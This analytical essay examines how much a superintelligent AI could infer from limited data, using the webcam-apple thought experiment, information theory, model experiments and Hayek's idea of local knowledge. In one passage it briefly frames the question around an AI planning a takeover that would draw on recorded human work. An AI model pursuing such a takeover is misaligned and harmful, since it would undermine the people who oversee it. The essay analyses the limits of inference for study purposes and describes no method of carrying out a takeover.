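Forethought argues that AI systems that automate AI research could develop learning methods at least as data-efficient as people, and notes that in-context learning is already much more efficient than training. But it holds that these systems would still need real-world data to learn real jobs. It imagines a thousand people in each occupation wearing cameras and recording their screens for four months, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience in each. To learn skills specific to one post, the AI would have to follow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice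 would. Forethought adds that firms may refuse to share their data, though it expects competition to make most of them share it eventually.

This forecast is about as favourable as any made in detail, and it relies on local people throughout. It depends on them more as the knowledge becomes more local, because an occupation has thousands of members who can wear cameras, but the village has only one schoolteacher.

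Reed argues against relying on efficiency at all, because even a far more efficient learner gains nothing where there is no relevant data, and Reed thinks this is the usual situation. Programmers have left a public record of their actual work, because code is text, but for most other activities people have left only descriptions and advice. A model that has read all the published advice on a board game can write persuasively about strategy and still play badly. Reed also argues, following Hayek, that some data cannot exist in advance. What customers will pay for is unsettled until somebody offers it to them, so a simulation has nothing to copy.

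A system may not need to know everything beforehand if it can learn fast enough once it arrives. Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre, whether human or artificial, could perfect this ability without a variety of real problems to test it on. Forethought disagrees, arguing that a company could develop a learning method on some digital tasks and check it on very different ones. A network that has learned chess is no good at Go, but the method that trained it, AlphaZero, can train networks to master either game.

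The later evidence favours Forethought on this point. When Reed wrote in May 2026, frontier models had recently scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Within months, frontier models were learning its games about as efficiently as people. This does not affect Reed's argument about absent data, because even a system that could learn a village's affairs within an hour of arriving would first have to get there or find someone there who would talk to it.

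### Answers that cost too much to compute

So far, a "perfect learner" has meant one that sees everything the data imply. No machine can do this in general. An ideal Bayesian reasoner keeps a probability for every hypothesis and updates all of them after each observation. An ordinary computer could do that for a billion hypotheses. But ten yes-or-no facts about each of 1,000 households can combine in 2^10,000 ways, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and even 300 such facts have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the facts were independent, the planner could handle each one separately. When families share boats, debts and grain stores, the facts depend on one another, and the planner usually has to approximate. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, the ideal that Yudkowsky invokes. *Amount of Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many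 writers in Yudkowsky's tradition publish, concedes that the true calculation is usually intractable.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from some data and what a real system can infer from it. If someone mentions having three siblings, a brother, a sister and one more, no intelligence can tell the sex of the third, because the statement does not contain it. A map, however, contains everything needed to find the shortest route through a list of cities, but finding it may take an enormous amount of computation.

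Suppose the planner wants the shortest delivery route through 25 villages. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost ten million years to check them all. Using better methods than checking every route, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. No known method is fast on every map, but clever methods can solve a great many problems that would otherwise be out of reach. The essay acknowledges that hard problems of this kind do not prove that learning has similar limits.

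*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* mainly argues that inference proceeds in steps, and that a system can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it worked out earlier, as a child who has memorised the multiplication table no longer has to add repeatedly. The essay concludes that no superintelligence can begin by knowing nothing, and that the first stretch of learning must be slow for any system. It does not establish how slow, because it shows that some minimum number of steps must exist but only assumes that the number is large.

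This objection is reasonable against a mind that is supposed to start from nothing and deduce general relativity from webcam footage. It is weaker against an AI planning a takeover, which would have taken most of those steps in training and would start with centuries of recorded human work.

### Making hidden information usable

Computation can matter a great deal even when the data stay the same. Suppose the planner intercepts the visitor's 300-word report on the village, but the report is encrypted with a 128-bit key. Only one key is likely to turn the 1,800 characters of cipher into readable English. By Shannon's measure, the planner therefore has almost all the information in the report, but it can't read any of it. Trying all the keys at a billion billion a second would take about ten trillion years. If someone gives the planner the key, or it finds a flaw in the cipher, it can read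 the whole report.

Mutual information is the same in both situations. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that tells them apart. They begin with the set V of prediction rules that a particular observer is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any rule in the set achieves when it predicts Y without seeing the data X, and H_V(Y | X) the lowest it achieves with them. The usable information is the difference:

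I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set it can be much less.

Suppose, for example, that a ferry runs in normal water but stops in low and high water, and that these three river levels are equally likely and numbered −1 (low), 0 (normal) and 1 (high). The level determines whether the ferry runs, so the mutual information between the two is 0.92 bits. A clerk can use only rules on which the chance of a crossing steadily rises or steadily falls as the number increases. None of these rules predicts better than giving a crossing a one-in-three chance every time, so the clerk's usable information is zero. If an assistant squares the numbers, low and high water both become 1 and normal water stays 0. A falling rule then predicts the ferry perfectly, and the clerk's usable information rises to 0.92 bits.

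The assistant only did a calculation on data the clerk already had, without adding any observations. Further calculation could not raise the usable information above 0.92 bits, because the level contains only that much information about the ferry.

Finzi and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from a whole body of data. They describe the data using a program that makes predictions within a fixed time limit, plus the bits needed to correct those predictions, and they choose the program that makes the total shortest. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, roughly the amount of structure the observer can learn. The correction bits are the part that still looks random. Enciphered text has almost no epiplexity for an observer who lacks the key, because all of it looks like noise. An observer with more computing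 time may find patterns in data that another observer has to treat as random.

This explains how AlphaZero could learn so much chess from the rules and games against itself. The rules fit on a page and determine which moves are best, but finding those moves takes computation. The location of a village's grain does not follow from any rules the planner knows. Long calculation can recover it from an enciphered list, or from two registers that nobody has compared, but not if the location affected no record.

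ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough measure of how far reasoning can replace observation. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the standard setup at several levels of reasoning effort. The model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost of the whole test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more. Even at maximum effort, it still had to press the keys to learn what they did.

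## General laws from a few observations

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. This claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he says the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but still "under direct consideration". He adds that the machine might guess the theory from a single frame if it showed how a blade of grass bends. His reason is that the mathematics need not come from the data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces some sixty years before Einstein used it, and a mind that had explored enough mathematics would already know it.

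It takes at least three frames of video to show an acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple released from rest at the first frame falls 5.4 mm by the second and another 16.4 mm by the third. The 11 mm increase is a measure of the acceleration. But constant acceleration fits any three positions, so testing whether the acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame.

Newton's and Einstein's theories make practically the same prediction for this fall. Near the Earth's surface they differ by roughly one part in a billion, which over 22 mm is less than the width of an atom. Any evidence the frames provide for relativity is therefore equally evidence for Newton's theory.

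### Weighing hypotheses by their length

Yudkowsky's standard for a perfect reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis h as a computer program that predicts the observations. If the program is ℓ(h) bits long in some fixed programming language, its weight before any data arrive is

w(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h))

Each additional bit halves the weight. Someone who wrote programs by tossing a coin for every bit would produce a given 10-bit program once in 1,024 tries, and a given 20-bit program about once in a million. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the likelihood of the data. For relativity (R) and a rival (N), the result is

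log₂(odds of R against N) = ℓ(N) − ℓ(R) + log₂[P(data | R) / P(data | N)]

This scheme favours laws because they make programs shorter. A program can always reproduce a film by listing every pixel, but if another program computes the apple's path from a short rule and is a thousand bits shorter as a result, it starts with 2^1,000 times the weight. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story follow a rough version of this idea. They show gifted students only the first 32 of a grid's 256 rows, then check the students' theories against the other 224. Everyone in the story assumes that the complicated models fitted to the whole message are worthless.

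Suppose that relativity takes 500 bits more to write down than its rival (an invented figure) and that both fit the three frames equally well. The likelihoods cancel, so relativity's weight relative to the rival stays at 2^−500, or about 3 × 10^−151, and another million frames of the same kind would not change it.

The claim depends heavily on what "consideration" means. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so relativity is under consideration before the camera is switched on. A real machine has limited computing power and must choose which hypotheses to work out. Yudkowsky's word "invent" suggests that relativity would be among those it chose. That is plausible for a mind that knew a lot of geometry, but the hypothesis would come from the mind's inventiveness rather than from the apple. To rely on relativity when making a decision, the machine would need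 to give it a substantial probability, and the frames do nothing to raise that probability.

The 500-bit figure could also be wrong, perhaps even in sign. Some defenders of the passage argue that relativity may be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler. Einstein's field equations take only a few symbols for a mind already fluent in curved geometry, and the flat space of Newton's theory needs describing too. A mind that already had quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, would find relativity close to unavoidable. But the machine couldn't get quantum field theory from three frames, or the laws of electromagnetism that made relativity natural for Einstein. If relativity did turn out to be the shorter theory, the prior would favor it from the start, and the apple would still have contributed nothing to its lead.

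### What a webcam cannot separate

titotal argues against a stronger reading of the passage, one that many of Yudkowsky's readers seem to have shared. On that reading, three frames and nothing else would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the machine's list, and one picture of an apple with one of some grass would make general relativity fairly likely. titotal acknowledges that "invent" might only mean writing the equations down. But a monkey at a typewriter could do that, and the interesting question is whether the machine learns something it can use.

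titotal first allows that the machine can turn the raw file into a picture, and that it could then work out a fair amount. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle shift further than those near its edges, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three-dimensional space. A third frame shows that speeds can change.

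The trouble starts with the cause of the fall. According to Newton every mass attracts every other, yet two apples filmed side by side drop together and show no sign of pulling on each other. To a machine that has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. titotal calculates the pull for two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, but makes it too weak by a factor of ten, having used the force in newtons as the acceleration without dividing by the mass. The corrected sum is

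F = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N

a = F / 0.1 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

Alone in empty space, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the two would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days titotal gives. The motion would still be too small for a webcam to detect. If a pixel covers half a millimetre of the scene, 1.3 nanometres is less than 1/300,000 of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. Averaging over many films might not remove the effect of the air either, because two apples close together disturb the air around each other and could drift together for that reason alone. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he used balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts,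 and titotal remarks that nobody does an experiment like that by accident.

The film also fits too many other explanations. The camera might be in a room that a rocket is accelerating upwards. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or objects might simply speed up whenever nothing holds them. Each of these is simpler than an unseen body 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple, with its centre millions of metres below the picture. Even a machine that guessed that masses attract each other could not tell whether the force falls off with the square of the distance or the cube, since the Earth's pull changes by only three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop.

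Defenders reply that any mind would imagine a world larger than the picture and soon think of planets. They add that an inverse-square law is the natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence from a point weakens as it spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Both points make Newton's law a better candidate than titotal allows, but neither is evidence that the force varies with distance at all.

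The accelerating room is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from it. His equivalence principle holds that nobody inside a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. In a larger room they can, because two apples dropped half a metre apart both fall towards the Earth's centre and are about 80 nanometres closer together after falling one metre. In an accelerating rocket, the distance between them would not change. A webcam's resolution is thousands of times too coarse to detect this difference. Still, a machine that took the rocket explanation seriously might be nearer to relativity than one that settled on Newtonian gravity.

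The blade of grass involves too many unmeasured quantities. How far it bends depends on its mass and stiffness, and the stiffness depends on structures inside its cells that a webcam cannot resolve. Nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from a webcam image either, because the webcam records only three numbers at each point, for the light that passes a red, a green and a blue filter. Some of titotal's critics had hoped to get at deeper physics through colour, since Max Planck took the first step towards quantum theory by studying the spectrum of light from hot bodies.

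Physicists could tell Einstein's theory from Newton's because they had far better observations. Mercury's orbit itself slowly rotates around the Sun. After allowing for the pull of the other planets, astronomers could not explain 43 arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree each) of this rotation per century, though titotal gives the figure as 38. Later, during an eclipse, they measured how far the Sun bends passing starlight. Relativity predicts 1.75 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun's edge.

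One suitable measurement can be worth more than any number of apples. Suppose astronomers know the unexplained part of Mercury's motion to within about one arcsecond, and their errors follow a bell curve. Then a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds counts against plain Newtonian gravity by

43² / (2 ln 2) ≈ 1,330 bits

which would wipe out a 500-bit handicap more than twice over. Even so, it would not have settled the matter. Astronomers at the time suspected an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which they named Vulcan. Seven numbers are enough to give a planet's mass and orbit, at a cost of perhaps 100 bits. On these figures a Solomonoff reasoner would prefer Newton plus Vulcan to relativity by 400 bits, until somebody searched for the planet and failed to find it. This would not have been a foolish preference, because the same kind of reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. But whether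 a planet is there is a local condition, and in this case the choice between two general laws depended on it.

titotal ends by revealing that the essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that include neither theory of gravity. Nobody could have deduced relativity from them, and a machine that has seen only a few frames cannot rule out that its own are of the same kind. One answer is that a rendered apple is still evidence of a world in which somebody makes pictures of apples. That is true, though it is a long way from there to the field equations.

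These arguments refute the stronger reading of Yudkowsky's claim. They are mostly compatible with his actual wording, but only because it commits him to so little. titotal also agrees that an AI given the same experiments as human physicists could work out the laws far faster than they did.

### Short laws and long pictures

Another defence is based on the number of bits involved. The known laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A modest webcam frame, with 640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each, contains more than seven million bits. If even a small fraction of those bits were relevant to physics, three frames would seem more than enough to identify the right laws.

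A hypothesis has to predict pixels, and the laws of physics alone do not predict any. The program must also describe the camera, the lighting, the apple with its blemishes, and the background. These details account for nearly all the bits in the picture. A program with different laws needs almost the same description of the scene, so the lengths of these descriptions cancel when the programs are compared, and the millions of bits are weak evidence about which laws are right. Solomonoff induction also gives a bit of law the same weight as a bit of scenery, so a clumsy law could outrank the true one if it happened to make the scene easier to describe.

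Some defenders accept this and estimate that describing the scene and camera takes about a megabyte, in which case a gigabyte of video should be ample. Nobody in the exchange measured either quantity. File size also seems to be the wrong measure, since successive frames largely repeat one another and none shows two small masses attracting each other.

The machine would also have to discover that the file is a picture. Readers on LessWrong faced a similar problem in a 2022 contest named after Yudkowsky's story, where they had to work out what a large block of binary data in no standard format represented. At least one succeeded. That reader later suggested that a machine might begin on titotal's apple by noticing that each point has three readings, which seem to measure three varieties of one thing. Another commenter thought the machine could infer a three-dimensional scene with three channels,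 but not that the channels stand for frequencies of light.

The contest shows that an intelligent reader can decode an unfamiliar format without instructions. But a person made the file on an ordinary computer, and the solver was a person who knew how computers store numbers, an advantage that a mind starting from nothing would not have.

### Models that stop before Einstein

Existing AI systems are hard to test on this because they have already read about relativity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment on the effect of such knowledge. The experimenters gave a language model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of competing accounts, three from the history of science and two made up, and asked which account in each pair was the reinterpretation. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory. The model chose correctly 87% of the time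 with the original names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the experimenters replaced every name with a neutral one. It still had a perfect score on the relativity pair, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever letters are used.

One remedy is to train a model only on old texts. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes giving a machine everything people knew before 1905 and seeing whether it comes up with ideas at least equivalent to special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space, time and motion. A committee would check the training procedure for bias, and the prompt could not hint at the answer. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested a similar test for general relativity, with a 1911 cutoff.

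The choice of year matters because Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that general relativity grew from, in 1907, and a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have read it. A model that passed either test would also have started from a whole scientific literature, including centuries of careful measurements. Passing would be a remarkable achievement, but it would tell us very little about what a model could infer from three frames of an apple.

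*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of an article in *Nature*, describes two groups that have built models of this kind. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 and tried to get quantum theory and relativity out of it. Hla gave it descriptions of experimental results, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation of the effect. Most of the time it failed, producing passages that sounded like old physics but did not explain the results.

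This failure is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because Machina Mirabilis is a weak model by present standards. A success would also have been hard to interpret, since Hla supplied the lift thought experiment and chose which experiments to ask the model about. Picking out the few puzzling results from the rest of the physics of 1900 was a large part of the original problem.

The other model, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question but do not report a test of it. Talkie could not be used to test it, because its training texts run to fifteen years after Einstein completed the theory. They tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. It wrote some correct one-line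 programs and made some small changes to the examples correctly. Given a function that enciphers a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the deciphering function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

It is hard to keep later information out of a collection of old texts. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie knew about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably from misdated books and later editors' notes. If relativity can leak in the same way, a model may appear to discover a theory it has read about. But poor data may make such models look worse than they should. In controlled experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine scans of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages.

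Researchers can avoid the leaks by simulating the data. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law. They hoped it would infer the law. Instead it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The model had plenty of data, so it failed because its preference for one simple rule behind all the systems was too weak. Solomonoff induction has that preference built in, and the experiment doesn't show how a reasoner closer to Solomonoff induction would do.

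*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers a case in which AI systems can find simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old texts, but still make no comparable advance in real physics. The reason might be that the undiscovered theories are too complicated, or impossible to test with the experiments we can do.

### Whether language models can "jump"

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the most direct argument that language models could not have found relativity. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, divides reasoning into induction, which finds a rule that fits many cases; deduction, which works out what a rule implies; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising. In his view, language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but they cannot make the abductive "jump" to new basic assumptions.

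Zahavy argues from history that Einstein did not find general relativity by fitting data, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all of it. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that heavy and light bodies fall alike, and Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, and Zahavy expects that it would have patched Newton's theory with something like Vulcan, the planet once proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. Deduction could not have provided the new theory's assumptions either, because it has to start from them. Zahavy thinks Einstein got them by imagining what a falling man would feel, and that a machine would need an interactive model of the physical world to do the same.

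Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive the field equations if it were given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even have avoided Einstein's worst mistake along the way. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then dropped them because they mistakenly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two years to find the error.

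This history supports Yudkowsky's argument as much as it weakens it. If Einstein reached the right theory when the evidence hardly favoured it, then a great deal of thought can sometimes make up for scarce data. But Einstein had much more to work from than webcam footage. He started from a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and the theory of electromagnetism, in which no effect is instantaneous. Generations of experimenters had produced the facts behind that conflict.

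Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, doubt that an imagined body is what the machines lack, pointing out that Planck needed no bodily imagination in 1900 when he proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts. They suggest that a system must suffer some physical harm from being wrong before it will give up its assumptions. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the jump into four steps and tests two of them by asking whether a model can give up its usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out. Several models could, but the experimenters supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to decide which conditions a theory of gravity should meet.

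Zahavy presents an argument rather than an experiment. It concerns present language models, so it would not apply to a superintelligence built differently, and it may not hold for language models much longer. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this real conceptual progress, because the AI introduced small new abstractions rather than only searching through the possibilities. The result is relevant to whether machines can invent hypotheses, but because mathematics needs no observations, it doesn't show how much data they need to choose between them.

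### Physics that nobody has taught

A test can use physics that is not in the textbooks so that a model cannot rely on answers it already knows. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three leading models ten or twelve plain descriptions of events in a world with different physical laws. The models had to propose rules that explained the events, restate the rules in a form someone else could apply, predict outcomes in new situations, and then review their own work. Each stage began in a fresh session, so a model saw only what it had previously written.

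In the easiest world, a body's speed depends on the force currently acting on it (F = mv in place of Newton's F = ma), so a block moves at full speed as soon as the push begins and stops when it ends. Another world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. In the hardest, which Zhang calls Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second. A weight on a spring that swings 10 cm at first swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

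Each model made five attempts at each world. An attempt passed only if the rules, the restatement and every prediction were right. In the two easier worlds, the set of rules also had to be concise and well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 |
| Aristotle | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 |

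The totals understate how well the models did. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, but failed three attempts only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Zhang also banned a list of modern terms, and an attempt in Aristotle's world could lose marks for calling one body "denser" than another because density was a forbidden idea.

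Other failures were more serious. Gemini fell back on F = ma in four of its five attempts at the simplest world. In Decay World the models made 60 numerical predictions and got the direction of change right in all of them, but its size wrong in 23. Typically a model assumed, without any basis in the descriptions, that energy was what decayed, and calculated everything else from that. The difference is large for a spring, whose swing would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds if its energy shrank by 1% a second. When the models reviewed their own work, they found nothing wrong in 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error in the rules, the restatement or the predictions.

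Most of these errors seem to come from a strong prior toward ordinary physics, which the models kept applying even when the evidence didn't fit. A superintelligence might make the same mistake in a strange enough world, or it might notice the difference at once. We can't tell which from 45 attempts by three models that their makers have since replaced. Newer systems have learned the unfamiliar rules of ARC-AGI-3 about as quickly as people do, though they could experiment as they went.

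Zhang's descriptions also helped the models considerably. A person had chosen which events mattered, put them into words, and removed friction and air resistance where they would cause confusion. That person had isolated the variables, which titotal says a webcam will not do. A perfect score would have shown that a model can infer laws from a dozen well-chosen sentences, but Yudkowsky's machine would first have to find the equivalent of those sentences in its pixels.

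### Every law and no starting conditions

Suppose the machine succeeds anyway, and knows every law of physics exactly. For an apple that falls freely from height y₀ with starting speed v₀ upwards, it can write

y(t) = y₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

and predict the height at any later moment. But the law does not supply y₀ or v₀. They depend on where somebody's hand was when it let go, and the machine has to learn them by looking. Laws of this kind only connect the state of a thing at one time with its state at another.

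General laws can make it possible to infer a lot from a few observations. Astronomers can detect a planet around another star, and estimate the length of its year, from a slight, regular dimming of the star's light, because they have already tested the relevant physics nearby. They cannot use the same physics to work out where the planet's islands are, since countless arrangements of land and sea would dim the star in the same way.

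The distant planner is in a similar position with its village, because it could not work out from engineering alone whether the bridge had survived the flood. Ten yes-or-no facts about each household take 4,690 bits for one such village and 9,380 bits for two. If all of known physics does fit into 8,000 bits, it takes up less space than those facts about two villages.

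## What makes a fact local

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) distinguished general laws from local conditions. He was answering socialists who believed that a central board could run an economy well if it had enough information. He allowed that a well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But he argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and that almost everyone has some of this that nobody else has. For example, someone knows of a machine that stands idle half the day, or of surplus stock that could cover a break in supplies. A shipper earns a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Hayek also used the phrase "local conditions" for part of what people still have to learn in any job after their training.

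Hayek held that local knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". To produce a statistic, a clerk has to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and a decision may turn on those differences. A district's grain total counts a dry sack on the near bank and a damp one across the river as two sacks. A board in 1945 worked with totals because it could not have read an entry for every sack, but a computer can, so knowledge too detailed for a statistic may still fit in a database. Hayek's reason is therefore too weak to support the conclusion the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) draws from it, that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed information. Somebody would still have to make the entries and keep updating them, though. Hayek thought economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change", and a list of last year's sacks may be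 useless after one bad winter.

Hayek's own solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or a factory has found a new use for tin. Hayek admired how little each of them needs to know. The example also shows the promise and limits of inference from a distance, since an event at one mine affects a price that anyone in the world can read, but they can't tell from the price which event it was.

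### Theories with blanks in them

Hayek returned to the problem in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He argued that a sound theory of an economy is like a set of equations with blanks for the particular facts. If someone knew the facts, computers could easily fill them in and calculate a prediction. He thought the "real difficulty" was finding out the facts, and that science could do little to help with that. He cited Spanish scholars of the sixteenth century who believed that the exact price of a thing depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it.

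Without the facts, a theory gives only what Hayek called pattern predictions, which describe the general shape of an outcome but none of its details. Someone who knows the rules of various ball games can soon tell which one a group is playing and what sort of moves to expect. To predict the result of a game between equally skilled players, they would also need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles from moment to moment. Hayek's essay *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), which *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* examines, gives Darwin's theory of evolution as the best example of a valuable theory that describes only a general pattern.

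Statistics can sometimes stand in for the missing facts. If each of the village's 1,000 households has a one-in-ten chance of having grain, independently of the others, the planner can predict that about 100 have some, and will be within 20 of the true number at least 19 times in 20. Hayek argued that this stops working when the outcome depends on how the parts are connected. Whether any of the grain reaches the poorest family depends on which families are related and who owes whom a favour, and the planner can't work that out from the one-in-ten figure. He concluded that specific predictions then require full information about every element. That seems too strong, because a planner who knew half of these connections would still predict better than one who knew none.

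*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* points out that Hayek's method implies two separate problems. In the "data problem", nobody can supply the values that the equations need. In the "theory problem", the equations leave out something important, so even complete data would not give the answer. A superintelligence might greatly reduce the theory problem, for example by realising that debts between families affect where food goes. It would then know exactly which facts it was missing, but would still have to obtain them.

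### Local, dispersed, tacit and unrecorded

Writers who apply Hayek to AI often treat four different properties as one. Knowledge is local if it concerns one place, person or moment. It is dispersed if many people each hold a piece of it. It is tacit if the people who have it cannot easily put it into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. It is unrecorded if nobody has written it down, filmed it or otherwise stored it. Each of the first four rows of this table gives an example with only one of these properties.

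| What someone might want to know | Local | Dispersed | Tacit | Unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge's load limit, which is in the road register | yes | no | no | no |
| What weather brings on potato blight, when ten farmers have each described one part of the answer in a letter | no | yes | no | no |
| How to steer a loaded boat across a strong current, which many films show | no | no | yes | no |
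| A cure for blight that one farmer has found and told nobody about | no | no | no | yes |
| Which households have grain | yes | yes | no | yes |
| How the schoolteacher senses that a particular feud is over | yes | no | yes | yes |

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* notes that Hayek distinguished knowledge of general rules from knowledge of particular circumstances, and did not count tacit knowledge as a third kind. People can have tacit knowledge of general rules, like the boatman's skill, which works on any river, or of particular circumstances, like the schoolteacher's sense of one feud.

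Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, define tacit knowledge as whatever some individual can see but society as a whole cannot. Their example is local demand for a coffee shop, which a corporation might miss even though the neighbours keep mentioning it. This knowledge is dispersed and probably unrecorded, but it is not tacit, because the neighbours can easily put it into words.

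Each obstacle has its own remedy. Anyone with enough time can collect dispersed knowledge by asking many people. Asking does not work well for tacit knowledge, but a camera may capture the skill in use. A planner that has only old documents can neither ask people nor film them, so its main obstacle is that so much is unrecorded.

### Short laws and long lists

Laws and local facts also differ in how far they can be compressed, meaning how short a description can be without losing anything. Suppose a clerk drops a stone, measures how far it has fallen after each of 1,000 short intervals, and writes the distances in a table. Apart from small errors of measurement, one line replaces the whole table:

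d = ½gt²

Another thousand measurements would not make the formula for falling objects any longer. If the table of measurements were lost, anyone with a stone and a clock could produce it again, because every falling stone follows the same law.

A list of which of 1,000 households have grain takes 1,000 binary digits, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Since only one household in ten has grain, a good code can compress the list to its entropy, about 469 bits. If the households are independent, no code can do better on average, and another thousand households would add about 469 bits more. If the only copy of the list were lost, data on households in another village could not be used to recover it.

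Real lists usually have some pattern. Suppose 200 of the households live on a hill above the flood line and 80 of those have grain, while only 20 of the 800 households in the valley do. Someone who has a map and knows these rates needs about 329 bits to specify the list, which is 140 bits, or 30%, fewer than they would need without that information. The remaining 329 bits are still particular to this village.

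Language models offer a rough test of the contrast. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning from facts such as the year a Chinese university's hacking contest began. Developers have packed skills into ever smaller models, so that on some general tests a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But nobody can derive the year a contest began from other knowledge. Common sense might narrow an institution's founding to the last 500 years or so, but identifying the exact year still takes about nine bits of information.

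Li tested models on some 1,300 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and compared 100 models by release date. If facts compressed as skills do, the scores of models of a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was a tenth of that, too small to distinguish from zero. Li had removed questions that a model could answer by reasoning, such as those about the research fields of AI specialists, which are easy to guess from where they publish. Some particular facts therefore do follow patterns. The answers were also on record somewhere, and the models only had to remember them. The result suggests that the newer models still had to remember the answers, even though they reasoned better.

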